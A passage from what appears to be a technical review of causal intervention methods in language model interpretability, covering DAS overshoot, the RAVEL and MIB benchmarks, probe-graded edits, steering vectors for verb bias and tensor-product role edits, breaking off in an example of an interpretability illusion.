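An excess could still be legitimate in one case. Suppose a plural subject changes two coordinates by 1 each, and the first change raises the preference for "are" by 2 while the second lowers it by 1. Swapping both coordinates then has an effect of 1 and swapping only the first has an effect of 2, even though the network itself produces both changes. This is plausible because Ahmad and colleagues found that later components counteract earlier ones even without an edit. Training DAS to match T would remove this excess too, so an excess that disappears when the loss is changed isn't necessarily artificial. The pairs that differ only in number rule out the noun's meaning as the opposing feature, but Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that they can't separate number from some other property of plural forms.

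Bao and colleagues (2026) had already argued that training an edit to maximise a word's probability encourages overfitting, and they proposed a variant called CDAS. It makes the same swap as DAS but trains it to match the probabilities of all possible next words in the source's run. The difference is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so overshooting counts as an error. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's readout experiment, CDAS had median effects of 0.91 to 1.06 times T across the models, although single cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95.

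### What DAS reports inside the network

In earlier layers, whole-state patching at one position usually has an effect smaller than T, because the states at the other positions still come from the base sentence. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured the effect of whole-state patching at each site, meaning one part of the sentence at one layer. In six models with up to a billion parameters, DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the sentence could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

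The choice of target also matters. Training DAS with a squared-error loss toward T still produced a larger effect than whole-state patching at most sites, because T is larger than the effect a single site normally contributes. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the same loss but used the effect of whole-state patching at the same site as the target, the learned effect was close to that target. CDAS has the same weakness as training toward T, since its target is the output for the entire source sentence. It avoids most of the overshooting at the readout, but it can still produce an effect at a site where the network produces none.

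This can distort a map of where a network uses a feature. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the "any" task in Pythia-1b, whole-state patching confirmed the route from "No" through "that" and "has" to the main verb. But at layers 6 to 8, swapping the DAS direction at "No" still gave 1.1 to 1.4 times T, while whole-state patching gave at most 0.06 T. Someone who looked only at the DAS scores would think the model still depended on "No" at those layers, when the information about negation had already moved to later words.

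At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T. Many disappeared when the researchers froze attention, keeping each later attention pattern as it was in the base's run. This suggests that the swap had redirected attention to the edited word. Across all sites, freezing attention removed a median of 16% to 26% of the DAS effect on agreement, compared with 57% to 72% on filler-gap sentences and words such as "any".

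The earlier studies of filler-gap sentences also used DAS, so the sizes of their effects need the same caution. Their main evidence, that directions learned from some constructions work on others, is less affected by this problem. At the readout, the excess often disappeared when the test sentences came from a different construction or template, although on one task it remained in every model when the template changed.

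### Reporting a learned effect beside the whole-state effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned direction.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with its margin of error. Because a site may matter only in combination with another, they patch it alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and use the larger contribution.
2. Divide the learned effect by that figure. If the ratio is clearly above 1, treat the excess as a product of the training objective, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
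3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the swap with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five edited runs per test pair. Their example uses Qwen2.5-0.5B and the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". The source sentence is the same review with negative words in place of the positive ones. Effects are expressed as multiples of T.

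| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | – | 0.01 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

By the DAS scores alone, "cherished" at layer 10 looks more important than "sweet" at layer 8. The whole-state effects reverse that order.

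Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported that a learned direction for sentiment reached 109.8% of the effect of replacing the whole sentence. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Because that interval includes 100%, the direction's effect may be no larger than that of replacing the whole sentence.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can hide an excess effect because it measures only which answer scores highest. If whole-state patching already produces the source's answer for every pair, a direction with three times the effect gets the same perfect score. When accuracy had room to improve, the excess was often visible. In 555 of the 1,103 readout cases where DAS exceeded T, DAS also produced the source's answer significantly more often than the source sentence did. This may explain why IIA exceeded Alpaca's accuracy, although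 Tanyel and Ayvaz didn't test that model.

Whole-state patching is an imperfect reference inside the network. The check copies only the last word of each part of the sentence and combines at most two parts, so it misses effects that need more. A ratio near 1 is also weaker support than it may seem. At the readout, the direction in which the sentences differ and the direction the output responds to both have an effect of about T, even though they are typically almost perpendicular. So the check can show that an effect is too large to be the network's own, but not which direction encodes the subject's number.

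## Changing one attribute of a city and leaving the rest

Researchers can test whether a direction carries a single feature by making the same edit under several questions. For example, they might replace part of a model's activation for "Paris" with the corresponding part for "Tokyo", in a subspace that should hold only the country. The model should then output "Japan" when asked which country Paris is in, but still output "French" when asked what people in Paris speak. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu et al., 2024) turned this test into a benchmark. City names suit the test better than agreement sentences do, because researchers can ask many questions about one city.

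### The cause and isolate scores

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has six attributes: country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The base prompt is an unfinished sentence to be completed with one of these attributes, such as "Paris is in the continent of". The source prompt mentions another city and sometimes doesn't call for an attribute at all ("Tokyo is a large city"). Huang and colleagues studied Llama2-7B and kept the cities and prompts on which the model did best, where its accuracy was 97.1%. They edited the activation at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the city's name.

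Every edit gets two scores.

- Cause is how often the answer changes to the source city's value when the prompt asks for the target attribute.
- Isolate is how often the answer keeps the base city's value when the prompt asks for a different attribute, averaged over those attributes.

The overall score is the average of the two.

Ordinary DAS trains only for cause, so its loss doesn't discourage a subspace that changes the language along with the country. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, whose loss for a city attribute A is

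L = L_cause(A) + ⅕ Σ L_isolate(B),

where the sum runs over the other five attributes B. L_cause is the cross-entropy for the source's value of A, and L_isolate is the cross-entropy for the base's value of B after the same swap. The balance between changing and preserving is the researcher's choice. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which applies multi-task DAS to the language attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, samples training pairs about language at a ratio of 5:1 to pairs about the other attributes.

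### Probes, unsupervised features, neurons and directions

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to swap. PCA and sparse autoencoders find directions or features without labels, so a classifier picked the ones relevant to each attribute. The probe method searches for the subspace whose removal most hurts a linear classifier. The neuron mask, which also has a multi-task version, trains on the same swaps as DAS but is limited to selecting individual neurons.

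The table gives the percentages for cities that were absent from training.

| Method | Isolate | Cause | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 35.2 | 42.2 | 38.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 81.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 |
| Probe | 51.6 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Neuron mask | 52.6 | 61.0 | 56.8 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 63.8 | 59.9 | 61.8 |
| DAS | 51.3 | 73.0 | 62.1 |
| Multi-task DAS | 89.8 | 57.1 | 73.4 |

Ordinary DAS changes the target more often than any other method, but it also changes other attributes about half the time. Multi-task DAS changes the target somewhat less often, but it improves by a much larger margin at leaving other attributes unchanged. Across all five entity types, multi-task DAS scored 60.1, ordinary DAS 56.5 and the neuron mask 52.2.

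An edit that did nothing would average close to 50, because the model would keep nearly all its original answers and change none. For example, on the birth years of Nobel laureates, the neuron mask did almost nothing but still averaged above 49, with an isolate score of 98.6% and a cause score of 0.3%. Across all entity types, the probe and the sparse autoencoder averaged just under 49, so on this measure they were no better than leaving the model alone.

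A probe can read a feature accurately without isolating it. When the test used familiar cities in new prompts, linear probes read every city attribute with accuracy that rounded to 100%. But in the same test, swapping the probe method's country subspace changed the country 84.7% of the time and preserved the other attributes only 22.4% of the time. A probe can predict a familiar city's country from features that identify the city. A subspace found this way would encode the city's identity, so swapping it would change the other attributes too.

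Even multi-task DAS did not separate country from language well. For unseen cities, intervening on its language subspace changed the language 51.7% of the time (the cause score), with an isolate score of 86.4%. With new prompts, the cause score fell to 20.0%. Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, while language and continent were easier. All five methods trained with labels had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from how the model encodes these attributes.

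Editing the country subspace changed the country fairly often from layer 8 onward, but the isolate score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Larger subspaces generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolate score.

### Newer scores on the same questions

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes RAVEL's questions about country, continent and language in a wider benchmark of interpretability methods. It reports the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the expected answer. Half the prompts ask about the edited attribute and half about another one, so an edit that did nothing would get at least half of them right. The table shows the results for each method at its best layer in Llama-3.1 8B. The last row comes from a 2025 competition on the same benchmark.

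| What the edit swaps | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS subspace | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with a non-linear step | 89 | 79 | 79 |

DAS also scored highest in Gemma-2 2B. Autoencoder features scored one point higher than neurons on two attributes and nine points lower on the third, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the features are no better than neurons as units for such edits. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 result because they used large public autoencoders instead of training a small one. *C²R* (2026) adds a constraint to the training of sparse autoencoders and reports RAVEL scores about the same as its unmodified baseline's.

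Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported the competition entry in the last row. They warn that non-linear methods can be flexible enough to find features the model doesn't have, and call for more controls before anyone interprets the higher scores as better explanations.

DAS has to search every candidate position separately. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to choose the positions and the subspace. This network receives a description, such as "the country of a city", and the model's activations on both prompts. For "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", it pairs the token "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris". HyperDAS achieved the best RAVEL scores of its time on Llama3-8B, and scored even higher with a separate network for each type of entity.

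This flexibility creates a shortcut. If the second network has access to both the attribute to change and the attribute queried in the base prompt, it can swap the whole activation when the two match and nothing when they differ. It could then score well on both cause and isolation even if the model stored all of a city's attributes in one inseparable code. Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt to prevent a trivial solution. Ordinary multi-task DAS can't use this shortcut because it applies the same subspace regardless of the question.

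All these scores also assume that the attributes are separate variables. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes, the expected effect of a swap on this task comes from the benchmark's causal model, not from measurements of the language model. Suppose a model infers the language spoken in Paris from the country it has stored for Paris. A perfect edit of the country would also change the language, and RAVEL would count that as a failure. Woodward's conditions forbid effects that bypass the edited variable, but this effect passes through it.

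In Llama2-7B, editing along the DAS subspace for language also changed the country. That shouldn't happen if the model only derives language from country, so one-way inference probably doesn't explain the whole overlap. Overlapping directions for the two attributes would explain the effects in both directions.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

RAVEL evaluates an edit by the model's answers, whereas Canby and colleagues apply probes to the edited activation before the rest of the network processes it. They test BERT on Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where the hidden verb is "locks" or "lock". The edit, made at the verb's position, should change the encoded grammatical number of the subject ("boy") but not that of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

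They used 40% of the sentences to train the probes that guide the edits, another 40% to train the validation probes that evaluate the edits, and the rest for testing. In the validation probes' sentences, they made the two nouns' numbers independent, so that neither probe could predict its noun's number from the other noun. They left the correlation in the editing probes' data because researchers often can't remove such correlations in practice.

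Let δ be the total variation distance between two probe outputs. For a feature with two values, this is the difference between the two probabilities of "plural". The scores are

completeness of a counterfactual edit = 1 − δ(after, target value)

completeness of an erasure = 1 − 2δ(after, 50% plural)

selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before) / largest possible δ

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

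Suppose a validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 90% after an edit. Completeness is 0.9 if the edit was meant to make the subject plural, but only 0.2 if it was meant to erase the subject's number. If the edit also lowers the other noun's probability of "plural" from 80% to 60%, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which stays low unless both are high. An edit that does nothing scores 0, instead of the roughly 50% it would get from an ordinary average. Applying the harmonic mean to the two RAVEL columns for cities would lower the sparse autoencoder's score from 52.8 to 36.8, below PCA's 38.4, while the score for multi-task DAS would fall only from 73.4 to 69.8.

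The table gives the scores for BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength. The three gradient methods follow a non-linear probe's gradient. FGSM takes one step, PGD takes many small steps, and AutoAttack combines several attacks.

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
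| PGD | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Erasure by iterative projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Erasure by RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

RLACE finds the subspace to erase by setting a projection against a classifier that tries to recover the feature.

No method did well on both criteria in every layer. Making an edit stronger generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, which affects how to interpret an edit's effect on the verb. AlterRep reversed nearly all of BERT's verb choices at most strengths. The gradient edits could lower accuracy as much, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where they also disturbed the other noun more.

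The selectivity figures come from a limited measurement. Only about one in six test sentences has a second noun of the required kind, and the validation probe for that noun's grammatical number was 88.4% accurate. Always guessing "singular" would be right for about 82% of those nouns in the test set, so the probe may miss much of what an edit does to them.

### What this says about editing and ablation

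The counterfactual edits were more complete and more reliable than the erasures in all layers. AlterRep and iterative projection used the same classifiers and differed only in the value they left along the classifiers' directions, so this result favours replacing a feature over removing it.

The scoring exaggerates the gap, though. Besides the problem that no ordinary sentence has a subject without number, an erasure counts as fully complete only if a probe returns exactly 50% afterwards. About 70% of the subjects are singular, so if the probe returned that proportion after a perfect erasure, completeness would be only 0.6. The validation probes are also non-linear, whereas both erasers target linear information. With linear validation probes, the erasers' completeness rose, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Canby and colleagues didn't test LEACE.

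None of these methods ablates a neuron, so the study isn't evidence that editing a direction works better than zeroing a neuron. In RAVEL, DAS learns which directions to edit, while the neuron mask learns which neurons to edit. Both take replacement values from a second prompt and are trained on the resulting answers. DAS scored higher, and did so again in the multi-task versions and in *MIB*. Some of its lead may come from its greater freedom to fit the training data, even though the test items were new.

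These results support both parts of Millière and Buckner's case for editing distributed representations, that directions separate features better than neurons do and that replacing a feature changes it more completely than removing it. But the results only measure how well an edit changes the intended feature. A precise edit allows a better test of whether BERT uses number, but the evidence still has to come from how the edit affects the verb BERT predicts.

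### An edit that follows the output instead of a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, dispense with the editing probe. Their method, HDMI (hidden-state driven margin intervention), follows the gradient of the model's own preference between two words. To change "is" to "are", it repeatedly moves the activation in the direction that most increases

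M = score of "are" − score of "is".

In the last layer, where they ran their main experiments, a word's score is the dot product of the activation with that word's output weights, plus a constant. The gradient of M is therefore the same at every step, and each step of size η gives

h′ = h + η(w_are − w_is).

They took 30 steps with η = 1. Both terms in M matter, because pushing towards "are" alone can also raise the score of "is". Dropping "is" from the objective reduced completeness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.94 to 0.74.

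Khorasani and colleagues graded HDMI with validation probes, following Canby and colleagues. These are the scores for completeness (C), selectivity (S) and reliability (R) on the Wikipedia agreement sentences.

| Edit | Llama-3-8B: C | S | R | Pythia-70M: C | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
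| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The figures for PGD in Pythia-70M are uncertain, because an appendix lists its reliability as 0.47 and all three scores there are identical to those for Llama. The gradient baselines may also have changed the activations too much. Khorasani and colleagues tried limits of 0.5, 1 and 10 on the change to each neuron, while the best limit in BERT's last layer was 0.112. The models' activations differ in scale, so these limits aren't directly comparable, but a finer search might have improved the baselines.

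HDMI was also the most reliable method on CausalGym's agreement sentences with a prepositional phrase, at 0.97 in both models. On those with an object relative clause ("that the customers hated"), every method had a selectivity of 1.00 in both models. That score probably means little, because the property that edits to CausalGym sentences were supposed to preserve was the kind of the last preposition before the verb. If these sentences contain no preposition, that property never varies and the validation probe has nothing to detect.

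A more basic limit is that HDMI optimises the change in the verb, so that change can't also show that the model normally uses the subject's number. In the last layer, the edit adds the difference between two words' output weights to the activation that the model turns into a word. High completeness doesn't show this use either, because a probe at that point can read number from the verb form the model is about to produce. Pushing the activation towards "are" would therefore make the probe output "plural" even if nothing about the subject had changed.

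HDMI is therefore better suited to controlling an output than to testing a hypothesis about how the model computes it. Using it in an early layer would be more informative if the edit also changed outputs it wasn't optimised to change, such as switching "itself" to "themselves" later in the sentence.

### Grading one probe's edit with another probe

Training the grader on separate sentences doesn't remove every weakness that the two probes share. If subject number usually occurs with some other property in the training text, both probes may learn to read that property. Canby and colleagues removed this problem for one known correlate, the number of the nearby noun, but others may remain.

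Both probes are also trained only on unedited activations. An edit can move an activation to a region where neither had training examples, and their predictions there depend on how each classifier extrapolates. Their agreement there is therefore weak evidence that the edited activation resembles that of a real plural subject. AlterRep's selectivity also depended on the type of validation probe, and was lower with linear probes than with non-linear ones, which can use information that a linear edit leaves in place.

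Even an accurate grader shows only what information is present. If the network stores number twice, as in Tucker and colleagues' example, both probes may read a copy that doesn't determine the verb. Canby and colleagues found that more reliable edits tended to change BERT's verbs more. This is somewhat reassuring, but less so for earlier layers, because they measured it in the last layer, where the probes and the output step read the same activation.

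RAVEL avoids much of this by using the network's own later layers to read the edited representation. If the model still answers "French" after an edit to the country, the information needed for that answer has survived in a form the model can use. However, someone has to write a question for every attribute to be preserved. For an edit to "author" in "The author that the teacher admires is happy", a comparable check would test whether the model still prefers "is" to "was" in the same proportion and still continues with words about writing.

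## Editing graded preferences and word roles in large language models

Most of the edits so far replace one value of a feature with another, such as singular with plural or France with Japan. Two studies from 2026 edit other kinds of features. One changes a preference that varies by degree, so the edit should move the output by a predictable amount. The other changes which word fills which role in a sentence, using an edit calculated from separate vectors for the word and the role.

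### Verb bias and steering vectors

English has two structures for describing a transfer, the double-object structure ("give the child the ball") and the prepositional one ("give the ball to the child"). Verbs differ in how strongly they favour one over the other, a preference that linguists call verb bias. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, measured it as

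b = p(prepositional) / [p(prepositional) + p(double object)],

averaged over many pairs of sentences with the same verb. A verb with b = 0.8 strongly favours the prepositional structure.

They relied on structural priming to test whether a language model uses this information. People tend to reuse the structure of a sentence they have just read, and language models do the same. The earlier sentence is called the prime, and its verb affects how much the preference for a structure shifts.

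They captured the effect of the primes in steering vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activations in one run and add to its activations in another. For each verb and structure, they gave the model several primes followed by one more sentence of the same kind, and recorded the activation at the last sentence's verb. They averaged the activations from ten such sequences to make one steering vector. They then added this vector to the activation at the verb of a new sentence that had no primes before it, and measured the model's preference between the two structures.

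The experiment used 50 steering vectors for each combination of 22 verbs and two structures, or 2,200 in total. It tested them on 250 sentence pairs for each verb, leaving out cases where the prime had the same verb as the test pair. The main results come from Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers. Two smaller Llama 3 models behaved similarly. From layer 15 onward, vectors from prepositional primes raised the preference for the prepositional structure with every verb, and vectors from double-object primes lowered it. At layer 10, both kinds of vector could shift the preference in the same direction.

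### Moving a preference to a chosen value

To find a direction for verb bias, Zhou and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce each vector to 50 coordinates, z, and rescaled these to have equal variance. They then fitted a regression,

g(b̂) = β₀ + β·z,

where b̂ is the bias that the regression reads from the vector. The function g stretches the range from 0 to 1 onto an unlimited scale, as the log odds ln[b/(1 − b)] do. To change the reading to a target b*, they moved the coordinates along β:

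z′ = z + [g(b*) − g(b̂)] β / ‖β‖².

The size of the edit depends on the verb. On the log-odds scale, changing a verb's preference from 0.8 to 0.2 takes a step of −2.77, while changing it from 0.6 to 0.4 takes a step of only −0.81. Zhou and colleagues moved only the five coordinates with the largest weights, but moving one or all 50 instead made no significant difference to the results. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2025) had already found the same pattern by editing a single component.

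They compared the unedited vectors with three edits. One replaced each verb's bias b with 1 − b, and the other two set every verb's bias to 1 or to 0. For each condition, they plotted the model's preference after steering against the prime verb's original bias and fitted a line through the 22 verbs. The unedited line sloped upward, because verbs that favour the prepositional structure pushed new sentences further towards it. As predicted, the line sloped downward when the biases were reversed and was flat when every verb had the same bias, with either kind of prime. Zhou and colleagues plot the lines but don't give numerical values for their slopes.

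These predictions test more than a switch between two verb forms can. Suppose the preference rises by k for each unit of a verb's natural log odds, and by m for each unit the edit adds. In a linear approximation, the slopes are as follows.

| Edit | Slope of the line |
|---|---|
| None | k |
| Bias reversed | k − 2m |
| Same bias for every verb | k − m |

The reversed line slopes downward whenever m is more than half of k, so even a direction with far too strong an effect would pass that test. A flat line requires m to equal k, so the edit must change the preference as much as a natural difference between verbs does. If the direction had no effect, all the lines would coincide. If every edit pushed the model towards one structure by a fixed amount, the line would move up or down but keep its slope.

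The flat lines are less conclusive than they could be because the targets are at the ends of the scale. A preference can't go above 1 or below 0, so edits that push every verb close to a limit would flatten the line whatever m is. Setting every verb to 0.5 would avoid this. A comparison with random directions, which none of the conditions includes, would also help.

The regression might also have learned to recognise individual verbs instead of a general scale, because the 2,200 vectors share only 22 bias values. To check, Zhou and colleagues fitted it on 21 verbs and predicted the bias of the remaining one. The rank correlation between predicted and true values reached about 0.8 around layer 10 but was weak up to layer 7. Edits already shifted preferences at layer 5, where the direction may be partly specific to these verbs. Editing vectors from verbs left out of the regression would show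 whether it is.

### An error signal that the vectors contain

Surprising primes have larger effects on people. For example, a prepositional sentence shifts preferences more when its verb usually takes a double object. Psycholinguists call this the inverse frequency effect, and it suggests that readers adjust their expectations in proportion to their prediction error. An earlier study by the same researchers found the effect in language models that read the primes as text.

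The unedited steering vectors didn't reproduce the effect. For prepositional primes, the line sloped upward. It should have sloped downward, because verbs that rarely take that structure should shift the preference most.

Zhou and colleagues then asked whether the vectors contain the prediction error at all. They defined it as

e = b − s,

where s is 1 for a prepositional prime and 0 for a double-object prime. A verb with b = 0.8 gives an error of 0.8 in a double-object prime, which is surprising, and −0.2 in a prepositional one. A positive error should move the model towards the double-object structure. A regression could read the error from the vectors of unseen verbs, with a rank correlation of up to 0.91 in layers 17 to 23.

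Editing the error had no significant effect at layer 10, but editing it at layer 15 or later shifted the model's preferences. The table shows the predicted shift towards the prepositional structure after a double-object prime, if each unit of error changes the preference by m.

| New value of the error | Verb with b = 0.2 | Verb with b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| −b (sign reversed) | 0.4m | 1.6m |
| −1 | 1.2m | 1.8m |
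| 1 | −0.8m | −0.2m |

The results followed this pattern. So when Zhou and colleagues say that the model does not causally use the error signal, they mean that adding the unedited vectors fails to produce the inverse frequency effect, even though the vectors contain the information needed for it. They don't mean that editing the signal had no effect.

The edits are weak evidence that the model has a separate error signal. The pattern in the table follows from the sizes of the steps, so any direction that affects the choice of structure could produce it. The error also depends heavily on the prime's structure, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If the correlation of 0.91 covers both kinds of prime together, a regression that used only the structure would reach about 0.75.

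The error edits probably worked by changing the encoded structure of the prime. With that structure held fixed, raising the error means raising the verb's bias, which the earlier edits showed moves the model towards the prepositional structure. An error signal should have the opposite effect. A change in the encoded structure would also explain why the error edits began to work at layer 15, where the prime's structure first had a reliable effect.

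The negative result applies only to vectors taken from the verb's position. Zhou and colleagues point out that the error might appear later in the sentence, for instance after the first object, when the words so far show which structure the sentence has.

### Building a sentence from words and roles

Verb bias can change without affecting which word is the subject or object. Representing those roles poses a different problem, because simply adding up vectors for the words would give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same encoding. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this by combining each word with its role. They approximated an activation as

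E = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + c,

where fᵢ is a vector for a word and rᵢ is a vector for its role. The tensor product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, which produces a grid of numbers. W converts the summed grid into a vector of the same size as the activation, and c is a constant.

This example uses the sentence "The spy helped the poet" and ignores the verb. The word vectors are (1, 2) for "spy" and (3, 1) for "poet", and the role vectors are (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object.

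| What the grid encodes | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| "spy" as subject | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| "poet" as object | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Both together | 1, 3 | 2, 1 |
| The same words with roles exchanged | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

Each role has its own column here only because the role vectors are simple. With other role vectors and a general W, every word and role contributes to every number in the activation, so the encoding is distributed.

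The researchers' method, DISCOVER, trains the word vectors, the role vectors, W and c to match a network's activations as closely as possible. The user of the method chooses the roles in advance. McCoy and colleagues tested the approximation on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by substituting the approximated activations for the model's own and letting the model produce its answer. Across six tasks covering arithmetic, logic, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

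That test replaces the whole encoding of the input, so it doesn't show whether the model treats each word and role as a separate part. For that, they edited the real activation h. To replace "spy" with "astronaut", they computed

h′ = h − W(f_spy ⊗ r_subject) + W(f_astronaut ⊗ r_subject).

If the task is to put the sentence into the passive, the answer should change from "The poet was helped by the spy" to "The poet was helped by the astronaut". A different noun, a missing word or a change to "poet" would count against the hypothesis. Unlike DAS, DISCOVER never trains on the effects of edits, so it doesn't optimise for their success.

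In GPT-OSS, the activations of later words also contain information about "spy". DISCOVER therefore learns separate roles for the subject as encoded at its own position, at the verb and at each later word. The edit replaces "spy" at all these positions and in all 25 layers, counting the input word representations as a layer.

### How often the role edits worked

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. The average success rate was 90.3%.

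| Edit | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8 |
| Replace an item in a Python list | 99 |
| Change which Python function the program calls | 95 |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 97.8 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2 |
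| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8 |

Most of these examples are above the average, so some of the other types must have done worse. Some failures may not come from the edit, because GPT-OSS solved only 76% of the logic problems without any edit.

Moving a relative clause also tests verb agreement. The last three rows come from a task in which the model rewrites past-tense sentences in the present tense. Given "The detectives recognized the author who helped the poet", it should write "helps", because the clause describes one author. If an edit attaches the clause to "detectives", the model should write "The detectives who help the poet recognize the author". The input contains only "helped", so the model has to derive the plural form from the new structure.

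Replacing a word is a less demanding test than changing its role. Replacement worked almost as well when McCoy and colleagues edited only the word's own position. This edit changes the word's representation in every layer, including the input, so it is close to giving the model a different sentence. The same local edit worked much less well for changing a word's role, which suggests that information about sentence structure is spread over several positions.

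They also edited smaller networks trained to copy, reverse or interleave letters, with nearly perfect success. Edits to the activation at the full stop in seven language models were almost as successful, but a separately trained decoder, rather than the language model, reconstructed the preceding words. Those edits therefore show how the activation encodes the sentence, but not whether the language model uses that encoding.

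### Structure or word position

An edit meant to move "popular" from one noun to another might only change its place in the word order. McCoy and colleagues tested for this by comparing pairs of sentences such as these, shown in the present tense that the model should produce.

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
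- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In both sentences, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical roles it moves between differ from one sentence to the other. If the edits changed only word order, the edit calculated for one sentence should work equally well on the other.

The edits calculated for the right structure succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases. With prepositional phrases, as in these examples, the mismatched edits succeeded at most 7% of the time. They succeeded more often with relative clauses, reaching 61% in one condition where the adjective moved towards the start of the sentence. The edits therefore depend on grammatical structure, but in some sentences the vectors for different roles are similar enough that a mismatched edit often works.

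### Combinations that DISCOVER has not seen

DISCOVER might succeed without representing words and roles separately, because with large enough vectors it can memorise an encoding for each combination, such as "spy as subject" and "spy as object". McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some combinations from its training but included the same words in other roles. They checked whether it could approximate activations for sentences containing the withheld combinations.

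If a method identified the missing words but not where they belonged, guessing their order would be right with probability 1/n! for n unseen combinations, or one time in six for three. DISCOVER did much better than this for nearly all the networks, including GPT-OSS on five of the six tasks, all except arithmetic. The examples used to tune DISCOVER had two unseen combinations each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On these examples, accuracy was 43% for arithmetic and 94% to 100% for the other tasks.

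This generalisation sometimes depended on how the researchers trained DISCOVER. On similar tuning examples from three language models' full-stop activations, accuracy was zero until they added a penalty discouraging needlessly large word and role vectors, which raised it to between 86% and 90%. The penalty alone can't produce this generalisation, because DISCOVER can predict a new combination only if the activations contain regularities. When McCoy and colleagues built a network with an unrelated random vector for each combination, DISCOVER approximated the familiar combinations well but failed completely on new ones.

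These tests replaced the whole encoding, whereas the edits to GPT-OSS used combinations that DISCOVER could learn in training. To test composition and use in the same experiment, one could train DISCOVER only on sentences where "astronaut" is the object, then subtract "spy as subject" and add "astronaut as subject". The prediction would fail if the edited model wrote about the spy or put the astronaut in the wrong role.

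## Edits that succeed through a mechanism the network does not normally use

An edit can produce the predicted output by activating a part of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. So when an edit makes a model write about an astronaut instead of a spy, that result alone does not show that the model normally uses the edited encoding. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that edits along an arbitrary direction can easily activate such a part of the network.

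### A network with three hidden neurons

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons, which take the values (x, 0, x), and it computes

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The first neuron varies with the input x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

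Suppose the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and a researcher swaps along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the disconnected neuron and the dormant one. The hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a component of 4/√2 along this direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state.

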